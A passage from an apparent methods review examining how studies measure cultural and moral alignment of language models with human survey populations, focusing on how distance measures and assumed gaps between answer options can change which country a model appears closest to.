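How researchers handle missing answers also affects the averages. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues replaced "don't know", refusals and questions not asked with 0 before averaging. The scale starts at 1, so a 0 counts as stronger condemnation than "never justifiable" and lowers the average, although they argued that the replacement would keep missing answers from affecting it. If 10% of a country's answers are missing and the rest average 5.5, the middle of the scale, the country's average drops to 4.95, which rescales to −0.12 instead of 0.

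This error makes people look less permissive, which favours the paper's conclusion. It's unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because about half of all the answers would have to be missing to bring the survey average up to the score of even the least permissive model.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, changed both procedures. It rescaled each person's answer first and then set missing answers to 0, the midpoint of the new scale. This moved "don't know" answers from below the bottom of the scale to its centre. The paper also had 20 newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, reason about a country's norms and then state a score between −1 and 1. This is closer to answering the survey, but averaging five such scores still doesn't show how often the model would choose each of the ten options.

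Readers can check a claim that models are more permissive than people only if researchers ask the models each survey question many times, with its ten options, and report the share of answers in each category. Readers also need the same shares for each country, with missing answers counted separately. For 19 questions and 55 countries, that is 9,405 cumulative shares, which are too many to print but easy to publish as a data file. Readers can already calculate the country shares from the public WVS data, so the model answers are the more serious omission.

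The shares of people or models giving each answer aren't always enough. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same nineteen questions to compare American and Chinese models with people from both countries. They averaged each model's answers over 20 runs and found that every model they could score was more similar to Americans than to Chinese people.

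Before comparing, however, they standardized the nineteen ratings within each person and each model by subtracting that person's or model's average and dividing by the spread. This removes a general tendency to give high or low ratings, but it also makes each standardized rating depend on all nineteen answers. Changing the assumed gaps between answer options changes each average and spread, and therefore every standardized rating. Checking this result under other gaps requires each respondent's full set of answers and the answers from each model run, so that the standardized ratings can be recalculated.

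## Scores based on whole answer distributions

An average can hide how divided people are, and the most common answer can stay the same even when opinion changes a lot. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question in the same country years apart. In Bangladesh, 70.1% of respondents called army rule "very bad" in 1996 and 38.9% did in 2018, but "very bad" was the most common answer in both years.

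Many benchmarks therefore compare whole distributions, usually with the Wasserstein distance. Researchers choose it because it takes the order of the answers into account, as Czolgowski and Iyasele point out, but calculating it also requires a length for every gap between adjacent answers. Because the gaps sum to 1, the distance, written *W*, is a weighted average of the differences in cumulative share, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For Bangladesh, those differences are 0.121, 0.322 and 0.313. The distance is 0.25 of the scale with equal gaps, and any recoding leaves it between 0.12 and 0.32.

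Equal gaps can be defended without claiming that the steps are equal. *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (2026) sets every gap to 1 and interprets the result as the smallest average number of category boundaries that answers must cross. Under that interpretation, the score is exact. But the number of boundaries depends on the questionnaire as well as on people. If the survey had split "rather important" into two options, some answers would have to cross an extra boundary even though nobody's opinion had changed. A benchmark can support the claim that a model's values are nearer to one country's than to another's only if the gaps reflect something about those values.

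### A test at every cut point

Some closeness claims hold whatever the gaps are. To find out which, subtract the model's distance to population A from its distance to population B:

$$W(M,B)-W(M,A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\Bigl[\bigl|F_M(k)-F_B(k)\bigr|-\bigl|F_M(k)-F_A(k)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

The terms in square brackets don't depend on the gaps. If none of them is negative, no choice of gaps can make B the nearer population. If even one is negative, a recoding that gives nearly the whole length of the scale to that gap will put B nearer. Leaving aside ties, M is therefore nearer to A than to B under every recoding exactly when

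$$\bigl|F_M(k)-F_A(k)\bigr| \le \bigl|F_M(k)-F_B(k)\bigr| \quad\text{for every } k$$

This test is easier to pass than the one for averages, which also requires B to differ from M in the same direction at every cut point. Averages need that extra condition because a surplus of high answers can cancel a surplus of low ones, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the absolute differences.

Here is an invented example with four answer categories.

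| | *F*(1) | *F*(2) | *F*(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Population A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Population B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Difference between M and A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Difference between M and B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With equal gaps, M is 0.117 from A and 0.167 from B, so A is closer. But the test fails at the first cut point, where B is closer. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distances become 0.15 and 0.12, so B is closer. The order reverses once the first gap takes up more than half the scale.

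### When the model gives only one answer

Some studies compute the Wasserstein distance without mentioning it. In their European Social Survey study, Wightman and colleagues compare each respondent's answer with a model's most common answer and average the resulting scores over a group. Because this treats the model as having only one answer, the only way to turn the group's distribution into the model's is to move everybody to that answer. The average distance from the respondents to the model is therefore the Wasserstein distance between the group's distribution and that single answer.

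Their scores differ from the usual ones only in scaling. They divide by the number of options *R* instead of by *R* − 1, so a group's score on one question is

$$1-\frac{R-1}{R}\,W$$

A respondent at the opposite end of a five-option scale from the model still scores 0.2.

The cut-point test also becomes simpler. At each cut point, the distance depends on the share of people whose answers fall on the other side from the model's. Group A is nearer than group B under every recoding if, at every cut point, A's share on that far side is no larger than B's. For the model that always calls religion "rather important", 33% of Americans and 14% of Germans are on the far side at the first cut point, 43% and 61% at the second, and 20% and 26% at the third. Germans are nearer at the first cut point and Americans at the other two, so which group is nearer overall depends on the gaps between answers.

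Giving a single answer also limits how high a model can score. The best single answer is always the group's median, whatever the gaps between options, because no more than half the group can be on the other side of any cut point from the median. With equal gaps, the highest score a single answer can get on the religion question is 0.680 for the American answers, where the median is "rather important", and 0.738 for the German answers, where it is "not very important". Some of the difference in scores between groups may therefore come from how divided the groups are.

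Wightman and colleagues examined a related problem by scoring a hypothetical model that always picks the middle of the scale. Such a model has no opinions, but some groups still scored higher than others because their members gave less extreme answers. This pattern did not match the study's main results, but it could explain part of the result for some groups. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, respondents with more extreme answers had clearly lower scores.

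The ten models' overall scores ran from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. On average across the models, Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians, Protestants about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and women 0.0095 higher than men. Across 5,000 resamples of the respondents and the models' answers, the models' overall scores moved noticeably, but the differences between groups were stable.

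The resampling gives good evidence against chance, but it kept the gaps between answer options equal throughout. The difference between women and men is less than a twentieth of one step on a five-option question, so slightly uneven gaps might reverse it. The difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is nearly ten times as large, so it is probably less likely to reverse. Anyone could use the public survey data and the models' answers to check both differences.

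The average distance between a person's answer and a model's answer equals the Wasserstein distance if the model always gives the same answer, but it can be larger if the model's answers vary. Suppose half of a population answers 1 and half answers 2, and the model gives each answer half the time. The Wasserstein distance is zero because the two distributions are identical. But a randomly chosen person's answer and a randomly chosen model answer differ by one step half the time, so the average distance is half a step.

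### Measures that need no gaps

Three common measures avoid the problem of spacing because they compare the share of answers in each category and never use the category numbers.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl|P(i)-Q(i)\bigr|$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the Wasserstein distance when any two different categories count as 1 apart, regardless of how far apart they are on the answer scale.

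The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios of shares. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses it for five-category answers, with people as *P* and the model as *Q*:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is large when the model rarely gives an answer that many people give, and infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people give. Swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the result.

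Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon distance is always finite and is the same in both directions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) defines it by averaging the two distributions and taking the KL divergence of each from that average. The distance is the square root of the mean of these two divergences.

In the invented example, A is closer to M than B is on all three measures, and no recoding of the answers can change these values. Total variation is 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.21 and 0.27, and the KL divergence is 0.20 and 0.33.

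Another measure, the Kolmogorov distance, uses the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them. It is the largest difference in cumulative share at any cut point. In the example it is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so it also favours A. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026), a study of immigrants' and locals' views on gender roles, explains it as the largest difference between two groups' averages that an analyst can produce by giving the answers scores from 0 to 1 that keep their order. Total variation is the largest such difference when the scores don't have to keep the order.

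So under any recoding, the averages of M and A differ by at most 0.20 of the scale, and those of M and B by at most 0.25. These two limits come from different recodings. The one for A puts the whole scale into the first gap, and the one for B puts it into the second. With gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B is still nearer to M by the Wasserstein distance. A measure that doesn't use gaps gives the same result under every recoding, but it defines "near" differently, so it can't show that the Wasserstein result is stable.

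Ignoring order also has a price. Suppose 40% of people call religion "very important" and 20% choose each of the other answers. Two models each get a fifth of the answers wrong:

| Answer | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Rather important | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Not very important | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Not at all important | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Compared with people's answers, some of model X's are shifted to the next category, and some of model Y's are shifted to the far end. Total variation is 0.20 for both models, and their KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon distances are also equal. But X's cumulative shares differ from people's only at the first cut point, while Y's differ by the same amount at all three. X is therefore nearer to people under every recoding that preserves order, which measures that ignore order can't show. The Kolmogorov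 distance can't show it either, because it uses only the largest difference, which is 0.20 for both models.

Some researchers choose the measure according to whether a question's answers have an order. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used the Wasserstein distance for the 175 ordered questions in their selection from the World Values Survey and total variation for the 18 unordered ones. Elle made the same division but used the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered questions. This approach is sensible for unordered questions, but the scores for all the ordered ones still depend on assumed gaps between answers.

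Merzlyakova and colleagues report the average of the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances as well as each distance separately. Averaging makes a reversal harder but doesn't rule it out. In the invented example, B is no longer nearer with gaps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but it is with gaps of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

### How well two scores agree

Libovický tested whether a score based on averages and one based on whole distributions lead to the same conclusions. Four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The questions were slightly reworded to be less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". The models either gave a number immediately or reasoned first (chain-of-thought prompting). They either produced the most probable text each time (greedy decoding)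 or sampled from the likely continuations. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire, and Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one respondent.

The human answers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. One score was the mean squared difference from a country's averages, and the other was the KL divergence between the model's and the country's answer distributions. Libovický also compared the countries with one another to show what counts as a large distance. The table gives the KL divergence between countries in both directions. The model results are for English prompts.

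| Comparison | Mean squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.07 / 0.15 |
| United States and Germany | 0.016 | 0.16 / 0.21 |
| United States and Czechia | 0.017 | 0.11 / 0.17 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| Mistral (reasoning, sampled) and United States | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3 (reasoning, sampled) and United States | 0.059 | 1.47 |
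| LLaMA 3 (direct, sampled) and United States | 0.073 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3 (direct, greedy) and United States | 0.098 | 1.71 |

By mean squared difference, Mistral's answers in its best setup were about as close to Americans' answers as one Western country's are to another's. With reasoning and sampling, LLaMA 3's distance from Americans was smaller than the distance between Germans and Iranians by this score, but more than three times as large by KL divergence.

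Across all setups, languages and countries, the two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.465. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.717. Agreement varied a lot between models:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| EuroLLM | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.276 | 0.389 |

LLaMA 3's low correlation probably comes largely from one setup, in which the model answered directly and Libovický sampled its answers. Every KL divergence in that setup was at least 2.46, while none in the model's other three setups was above about 2. Its mean squared differences were unremarkable in all four. In the American results, sampling lowered the KL divergence in seven of eight comparisons and raised it by about three quarters in the other, which was this LLaMA 3 setup. None of these changes matches Libovický's description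 of sampling as often raising the divergence two- or threefold.

Which of two populations is closer can also depend on the measure. Americans' answers are very slightly nearer to Germans' than to Czechs' by mean squared difference, but nearer to Czechs' by KL divergence in both directions. EuroLLM's sampled direct answers in English were nearer to those of the United States than to those of Germany by mean squared difference (0.059 against 0.081), but nearer to Germany's by KL divergence (0.68 against 0.72).

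Equal spacing alone may not explain why the mean squared difference and the KL divergence give different results. Only the mean squared difference requires numerical distances between answer categories, but the scores also differ in other ways. The mean squared difference uses only the average of the human answers and takes account of the order of the categories. The KL divergence uses every category, ignores their order, and is very sensitive to rare answers.

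Squared difference and KL divergence can disagree about which model is nearer to people, even on a question with two options, where spacing plays no part. Suppose 10% of people say yes, one model says yes 1% of the time, and another does so 22% of the time. The first model is nearer by squared difference (0.008 versus 0.014), but the second is nearer by KL divergence (0.05 versus 0.14). The second is still nearer by KL divergence if people and model are swapped in the formula.

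*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports an even weaker relationship, and spacing is again only one possible cause. The study ranked survey topics by how much population subgroups disagreed, first by whether their most common answers differed and then by the average Wasserstein distance between their answer distributions. Both rankings put the same topic first, but their rank correlation was only 0.091. Two subgroups can share a most common answer while the rest of their answers differ widely, however the answer options are spaced.

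To isolate the effect of spacing, a researcher would have to compute the same score several times, changing only the gaps between answers. Libovický did not do this, so the correlations show that the choice of score matters but not how much of the difference comes from the gaps.

These scores also require many samples. The mean squared difference took about 100 conversations to stabilize and the KL divergence took several hundred, but most of the earlier studies that Libovický reviewed used between one and ten.

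### Answers that go together

Both scores treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the distribution of answers to every question and still combine answers in ways that people rarely do.

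Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to detect this. It compares two tables of Pearson correlations between the answers to each pair of questions, one calculated across a country's respondents and the other across a model's conversations. The distance measures the difference between the tables using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

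The distance between countries ranged from 0.64 for Germany and China to 0.95 for the United States and Iran. Mistral's best setup was 1.62 from Americans, though it was close to them on the other two scores. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. LLaMA 3 with reasoning and sampling did worse than Mistral on the other two scores but better on this one, with a distance of 1.29 and a correlation strength of 1.70.

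The paper concludes that models were consistently further from people than human populations are from each other. This holds for every United States result, but some of LLaMA 3's and Qwen's distances from China were below 0.95, which is within the human range. The self-correlation distance also has the spacing problem, because Pearson correlations use the category numbers.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

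Comparing the Wasserstein distance directly with total variation is more informative about order and spacing, because both use whole distributions and neither involves ratios. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) report both in *Emulate or Estimate?* for 59 four-option Pew Research Center questions on economic issues. They tested three pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant.

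In one task, the models played survey participants and answered each question 100 times in their own words, and another language model matched each reply to an option. The task covered Americans in general and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average errors, with the Wasserstein distance measured in steps between options, from 0 to 3. The even spread is a reference that gives each option a quarter of the answers.

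| Source of answers | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Even spread | 0.271 | 0.582 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 |

The ranking of the models barely changed between the two measures. Two base models with similar scores swapped second and third place, and every base model beat every post-trained one on both measures. In a second task, the models estimated the percentages directly. Claude Opus 4.6, which took part only in this task, came first on both measures, and only the two 7B versions of Olmo, which were almost tied, swapped places.

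The choice of distance matters much more when base models are compared with the even spread. Across three base models and seven populations, the base models beat the even spread in 20 of 21 cases by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by total variation. Grief-Albert and colleagues explain that the base models' wrong answers tend to fall near the right ones, which lowers the Wasserstein distance but not total variation. How much it lowers the distance depends on the gaps between answers, which the study sets equal. Whether a base model beats the even spread therefore depends on how much credit a near miss deserves, and the order of the answers alone can't always settle that.

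## Cultural maps and value-dimension indices

Some studies combine the coded answers to many questions into a few broad scores, such as coordinates on a cultural map, and then measure distances between those scores. The assumed gaps between answers can affect the result at each of these steps.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the best-known cultural map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

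Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024). The human data were 393,536 responses from the Integrated Values Surveys, which merge the WVS with the European Values Study. After exclusions, the map covered 107 countries and territories.

The map uses ten questions with very different numbers of answer options. Because the gaps between a question's options sum to 1, an analyst can freely choose all but one of the gaps.

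| Question | Possible answers | Gaps free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people can be trusted | 2 | 0 |
| Whether more respect for authority would be good | 3 | 1 |
| Whether the person has signed or might sign a petition | 3 | 1 |
| Most important aims for the country | 3 (after scoring) | 1 |
| Happiness | 4 | 2 |
| National pride | 4 | 2 |
| Importance of God | 10 | 8 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 10 | 8 |
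| Whether abortion is justifiable | 10 | 8 |
| Qualities children should learn | Index built from up to five picks | Weights of the picks |

To put the questions on a common footing, Tao and colleagues standardised each answer. They subtracted the average code *m* for the question and divided by the standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely the codes spread:

$$z_k=\frac{s_k-m}{\sigma}$$

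Here *s*ₖ is the code for answer *k*. Next came principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sums of the ten standardised answers that capture most of the variation between people. The weights depend on how strongly the questions correlate with one another. Tao and colleagues kept two of these sums, which together explain 39% of the variation, and rescaled them:

$$x=1.81\,PC_1+0.38,\qquad y=1.61\,PC_2-0.01$$

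A country's position is the average of its people's positions. Tao and colleagues asked the models the same questions, standardised their answers with the human averages and standard deviations, and applied the human weights. They then measured the straight-line distance from each model to each country.

Recoding the answers changes their averages, their standard deviations and the correlations that determine the weights. Standardising removes only the effect of the choice of zero point and unit. The trust question has only two answers, so recoding it changes nothing else, and its standardised answers stay the same. Its weight on the map can still change because the weights depend on the correlations among all ten questions.

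With as few as three answers, a standardized score depends on the assumed gaps between them. Suppose 50% of people say that more respect for authority would be a good thing (code 1), 30% don't mind (2) and 20% call it a bad thing (3). If the gaps are equal, "don't mind" lies 0.38 standard deviations above the average. If the second gap is three times as long as the first, it lies 0.07 below. A model that always answers "don't mind" would therefore be scored as less deferential than average with the first spacing and more deferential than average with the second.

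The index of children's qualities is a sum of the respondent's picks, which assumes that each pick counts equally. Each pick is a yes or a no, so scoring it doesn't require assuming equal gaps between answer options.

Computing the weights from polychoric correlations would stop them from depending on the numeric codes given to the answers. A polychoric correlation, like the ordered-probit model, treats each answer as a range on an underlying continuous opinion, and estimates how strongly two such opinions correlate. An analyst would still need a number for each answer to place a country or a model on the map.

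### Closeness to Western countries

When the prompt named no country, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan.

The broad contrast would probably hold if the gaps between answer options were moderately uneven, since GPT-4o is about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland. Some of the answers that produce this contrast also lie at the end of a scale, and a model that answers 10 on a ten-point question can't fall below any country's average on that question, whatever the gaps. The nearest country could easily change, because GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra differ by only 0.01. Anyone could check this by recomputing the map from the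 public survey data with several sets of gaps.

Tao and colleagues also tested cultural prompting, telling the model that it is a person born and living in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from the countries from 2.42 to 1.57 and GPT-4's from 2.69 to 1.65. The older GPT-3 improved only from 2.39 to 2.11. GPT-4o moved closer to 71% of countries, including Jordan, where the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, the country GPT-4o had been closest to without the prompt, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

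The 71% figure depends on weaker assumptions about the scale than the 35% drop in GPT-4o's average distance does. Counting a country as improved requires knowing only which of two distances is smaller. The percentage drop also requires a map unit to represent the same amount of cultural difference near Jordan as near Finland.

### A replication with twelve models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models and the 88 countries that had complete data. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, small open models from China, Europe and the United States, and AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic speakers.

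The ten models that could be placed on the map all landed in its self-expression half, but they were spread out. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and GPT-4o-mini was about 3.1 units away at (6.05, −1.72). The Chinese model Yi-6B, at (3.28, 0.53), was only 0.5 units from GPT-4o. The other two models could not be placed because Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompt wordings, and AceGPT-7B refused to answer the question on national pride.

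The 30 wordings came in three tones. A neutral prompt told the model it was a human being answering a survey question, a friendly one invited it to share its view openly, and a "combative" one told it to be straightforward and give its true answer. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Mistral's largest shift is almost three times the average improvement of 0.85 that cultural prompting produced for GPT-4o in the earlier study.

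That comparison is rough because the two studies built their maps differently. Tao and colleagues standardised individual answers, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad standardised country averages. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so the same model answer lies more standard deviations from the centre on Nguyen and Ahmad's newer map. Both studies nevertheless used the same two formulas to convert the results into map units.

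Nguyen and Ahmad may also have scored the question on national aims differently from usual. The usual index codes answers as 1 (materialist), 2 (mixed) or 3 (post-materialist). On that scale, the standard deviation of 30 answers can't exceed about 1.02, but they report 1.14 for GPT-4o. If the country data kept the usual codes, models and countries were scored on different scales for that question.

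The study tested whether the positions were meaningful by calculating a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. Noise was the standard deviation across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across prompt wordings, and signal was the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions.

These ratios use the answer codes too. Recoding the trust question multiplies all three standard deviations by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Recoding a ten-point question can raise or lower the ratio. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer on homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative wordings. How unstable that makes the model depends on how far apart those answers are, which can't be determined from the codes.

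### Hofstede's value indices

Another common instrument is the Values Survey Module (VSM) 2013, based on the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions on values and habits, each with five answers. Four questions feed each of six indices: power distance (PDI), individualism (IDV), masculinity (MAS), uncertainty avoidance (UAI), long-term orientation (LTO) and indulgence (IVR). Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, give the formulas from its manual, where *m* is the average answer to the numbered question:

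$$\begin{aligned}
PDI&=35(m_7-m_2)+25(m_{20}-m_{23})+C_{PDI}\\
IDV&=35(m_4-m_1)+35(m_9-m_6)+C_{IDV}\\
MAS&=35(m_5-m_3)+35(m_8-m_{10})+C_{MAS}\\
UAI&=40(m_{18}-m_{15})+25(m_{21}-m_{24})+C_{UAI}\\
LTO&=40(m_{13}-m_{14})+25(m_{19}-m_{22})+C_{LTO}\\
IVR&=35(m_{12}-m_{11})+40(m_{17}-m_{16})+C_{IVR}
\end{aligned}$$

The formulas subtract the average answer to one question from the average answer to another. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), question 18 asks about the respondent's health, from "very good" (1) to "very poor" (5), and question 15 asks how often the respondent feels nervous or tense, from "always" (1) to "never" (5). Both count toward uncertainty avoidance. "Fair" health cancels out feeling nervous "sometimes" only because both answers are coded 3. Subtracting them is justified only if the steps within each question are equal and a step on the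 health question is as long as a step on the nervousness question.

Language models often refuse such personal questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) reports that Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) filled in the missing answers with a neutral 3 in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*. If a model refuses both the health and the nervousness question, the two 3s cancel out in the index.

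The researcher chooses the constants *C*. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets them to zero. Hofstede's published country scores include unreported constants, so a model's absolute scores can't be compared with those country scores, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out. Researchers still make this comparison; *CulFiT* (2025), for example, scores models by their straight-line distance from Hofstede's figures for nine cultures.

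### Comparing differences instead of scores

Asseri and Asseri avoided the constants by comparing a model only with itself. They tested JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. The model answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender. They then subtracted one set of scores from the other, which cancelled the constants.

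In English, the difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas, measured along the direction of Hofstede's Saudi-American difference, was 87% as large as Hofstede's. Overall, it still departed from Hofstede's by 62% of the size of Hofstede's difference, mostly because the gap in long-term orientation was reversed. On that dimension, JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than its American ones, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American score.

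Subtracting one index score from another removes the constants, but the result still depends on the gaps. It combines four differences between averages, one per question, and each of those is a gap-weighted sum of differences in cumulative share, as before. The published figures allow a partial check on long-term orientation. Saudi personas rated doing a service to a friend as more important by 0.48 points and were prouder of their country by 0.77 points. Under the formula's weights, these two differences lower the score by about 38.5 points, so the remaining questions, on thrift and persistence, must raise it by about 5.5.

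A recoding would change the direction only if it made the thrift and persistence differences count about seven times as much relative to the other two. The reversal of long-term orientation is therefore fairly safe as a description of JEV's answers. The claim that JEV covers 87% of the national difference is less safe because it depends on the spacing between answer options on all 24 questions.

### GPT-4 between the United States and China

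Other studies measure distances to the published scores directly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared six models with the United States and China by adding up the absolute differences on the six indices. They chose constants that fitted the scores to a range from 0 to 100, or centred them on 50 where the range was wider or narrower.

Both DeepSeek models, though Chinese, were closer to the United States than to China. GPT-4 was closer to China when the researchers prompted it in English without naming a country, which surprised them.

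| Model, prompted in English | Distance to United States | Distance to China | Smallest total index shift that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no country named | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4, no country named | 191.75 | 127.75 | 32 |
| GPT-4, told to answer as a Chinese person | 165.0 | 161.0 | 2 |

The last column follows from the published index scores. Changing the model's score on an index by one point brings it at most one point nearer to one country and one point further from the other, so the difference between the two distances changes by at most two points. This test holds the countries' scores fixed because their original answers aren't available for recoding.

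In the last row, GPT-4 is closer to China by only 4 points. Luther and Brown collected 20 simulated surveys per condition. If one of the 20 answers about doing a service to a friend had been one category lower, the average would have fallen by 0.05 and the long-term orientation score by 2 points, which would have made the two distances equal.

Uneven gaps between answers could have the same effect. Suppose GPT-4 always answered "fairly proud" on national pride and "agree" on persistence. Both are coded 2, so they cancel in the index. If the first gap took up 23% of the pride scale instead of 25%, "fairly proud" would be worth 1.92, and the index would again fall by 2 points. GPT-4's published score on this index was 44, which equals the constant, as it would if all the answers cancelled.

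When no country was specified, GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States by a total of 64 points across the six indices. Long-term orientation accounts for 61 of those points, because GPT-4 scored 96 on it, against 87 for China and 26 for the United States. This surprising result therefore depends largely on how the formula for that index weighs thrift against friendship and pride against persistence.

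DeepSeek-V3's closeness to the United States is a much more robust result. One way to reverse it would be to shift the averages on 16 questions by about a quarter of a step each in the direction that favours China, up on half of them and down on the others. Each shift is small, but it would take a very unlikely combination of uneven gaps between answer options to produce them all. Fourteen of the 24 questions also share the same importance labels, so if the gaps depend on the labels, they can't vary freely across those questions.

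The constants alone can change a result. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a second study covering eight models and six countries, uses a constant of 31.5 for long-term orientation instead of 44. Applying the second study's constants to the first study's scores puts GPT-4, when prompted in Chinese, at a distance of 165.6 from the United States and 169.4 from China, so the United States becomes closer. The second study, using new answers, also found GPT-4 closer to the United States under this prompt (164.89 against 175.44).

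In the first study, only GPT-4.1 prompted in Chinese showed "strong alignment" with China, a label for total distances of up to 90. Its distance was 89.25. The same substitution of constants would raise it to 100.85, so the label would no longer apply.

### The country scores

The distance between a model's VSM 2013 score and a published country score would be hard to interpret even with agreed constants. Asseri and Asseri report that the manual warns against comparing new scores with published ones. Even two new sets of scores can be compared only if the people in the samples differ in nationality and nothing else.

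The country scores also come from earlier versions of the survey. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three of the VSM 2013 scales in 57 countries and found that the results correlated only weakly with other country scores for the same dimensions. A model could match people's VSM 2013 answers perfectly and still be far from their country's published score.

Some published scores have already undergone a kind of recoding. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* includes a version for researchers who want every score between 0 and 100. In that version, uncertainty avoidance falls from 112 to 100 for Greece and from 104 to 99 for Portugal, so Greece's lead shrinks from 8 points to 1. A model scoring 100 would be 12 points from Greece in the original file and 0 in the adjusted one.

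In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead checked whether a model ranks countries on each index in the same order as the published scores. This avoids relying on the constants in the index formulas or the distances between country scores, but the model's index scores still depend on the assumed gaps between answer options.

### Schwartz's portraits and value priorities

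The psychologist Shalom Schwartz instead described people and asked respondents how similar they were to each one. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 short portraits covering ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and conformity. The six answers run from "very much like me" (1) to "not like me at all" (6), and a value's score is the mean rating of its portraits, according to GESIS, a German social science institute.

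Some people say "like me" to almost everything. To correct for this, Schwartz advises researchers to subtract each respondent's average rating over all the portraits from their score for each value. The resulting centred score shows whether a value matters more or less to the respondent than their other values do. It is attractive for describing a model's values because it is meant to capture priorities.

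Subtracting the average requires every step on the scale to be the same length, both within a portrait and across portraits. The step from "like me" to "somewhat like me" must be as long for a portrait of a loyal friend as for one of someone who wants to be rich. Suppose a model answers "like me" (2) to both benevolence portraits and splits the rest evenly between "very much like me" (1) and "a little like me" (4). With equal steps, the other portraits average 2.5, so benevolence is an above-average priority. If the step from 1 to 2 is longer than the distance from 2 to 4, the same answers make benevolence a below-average priority.

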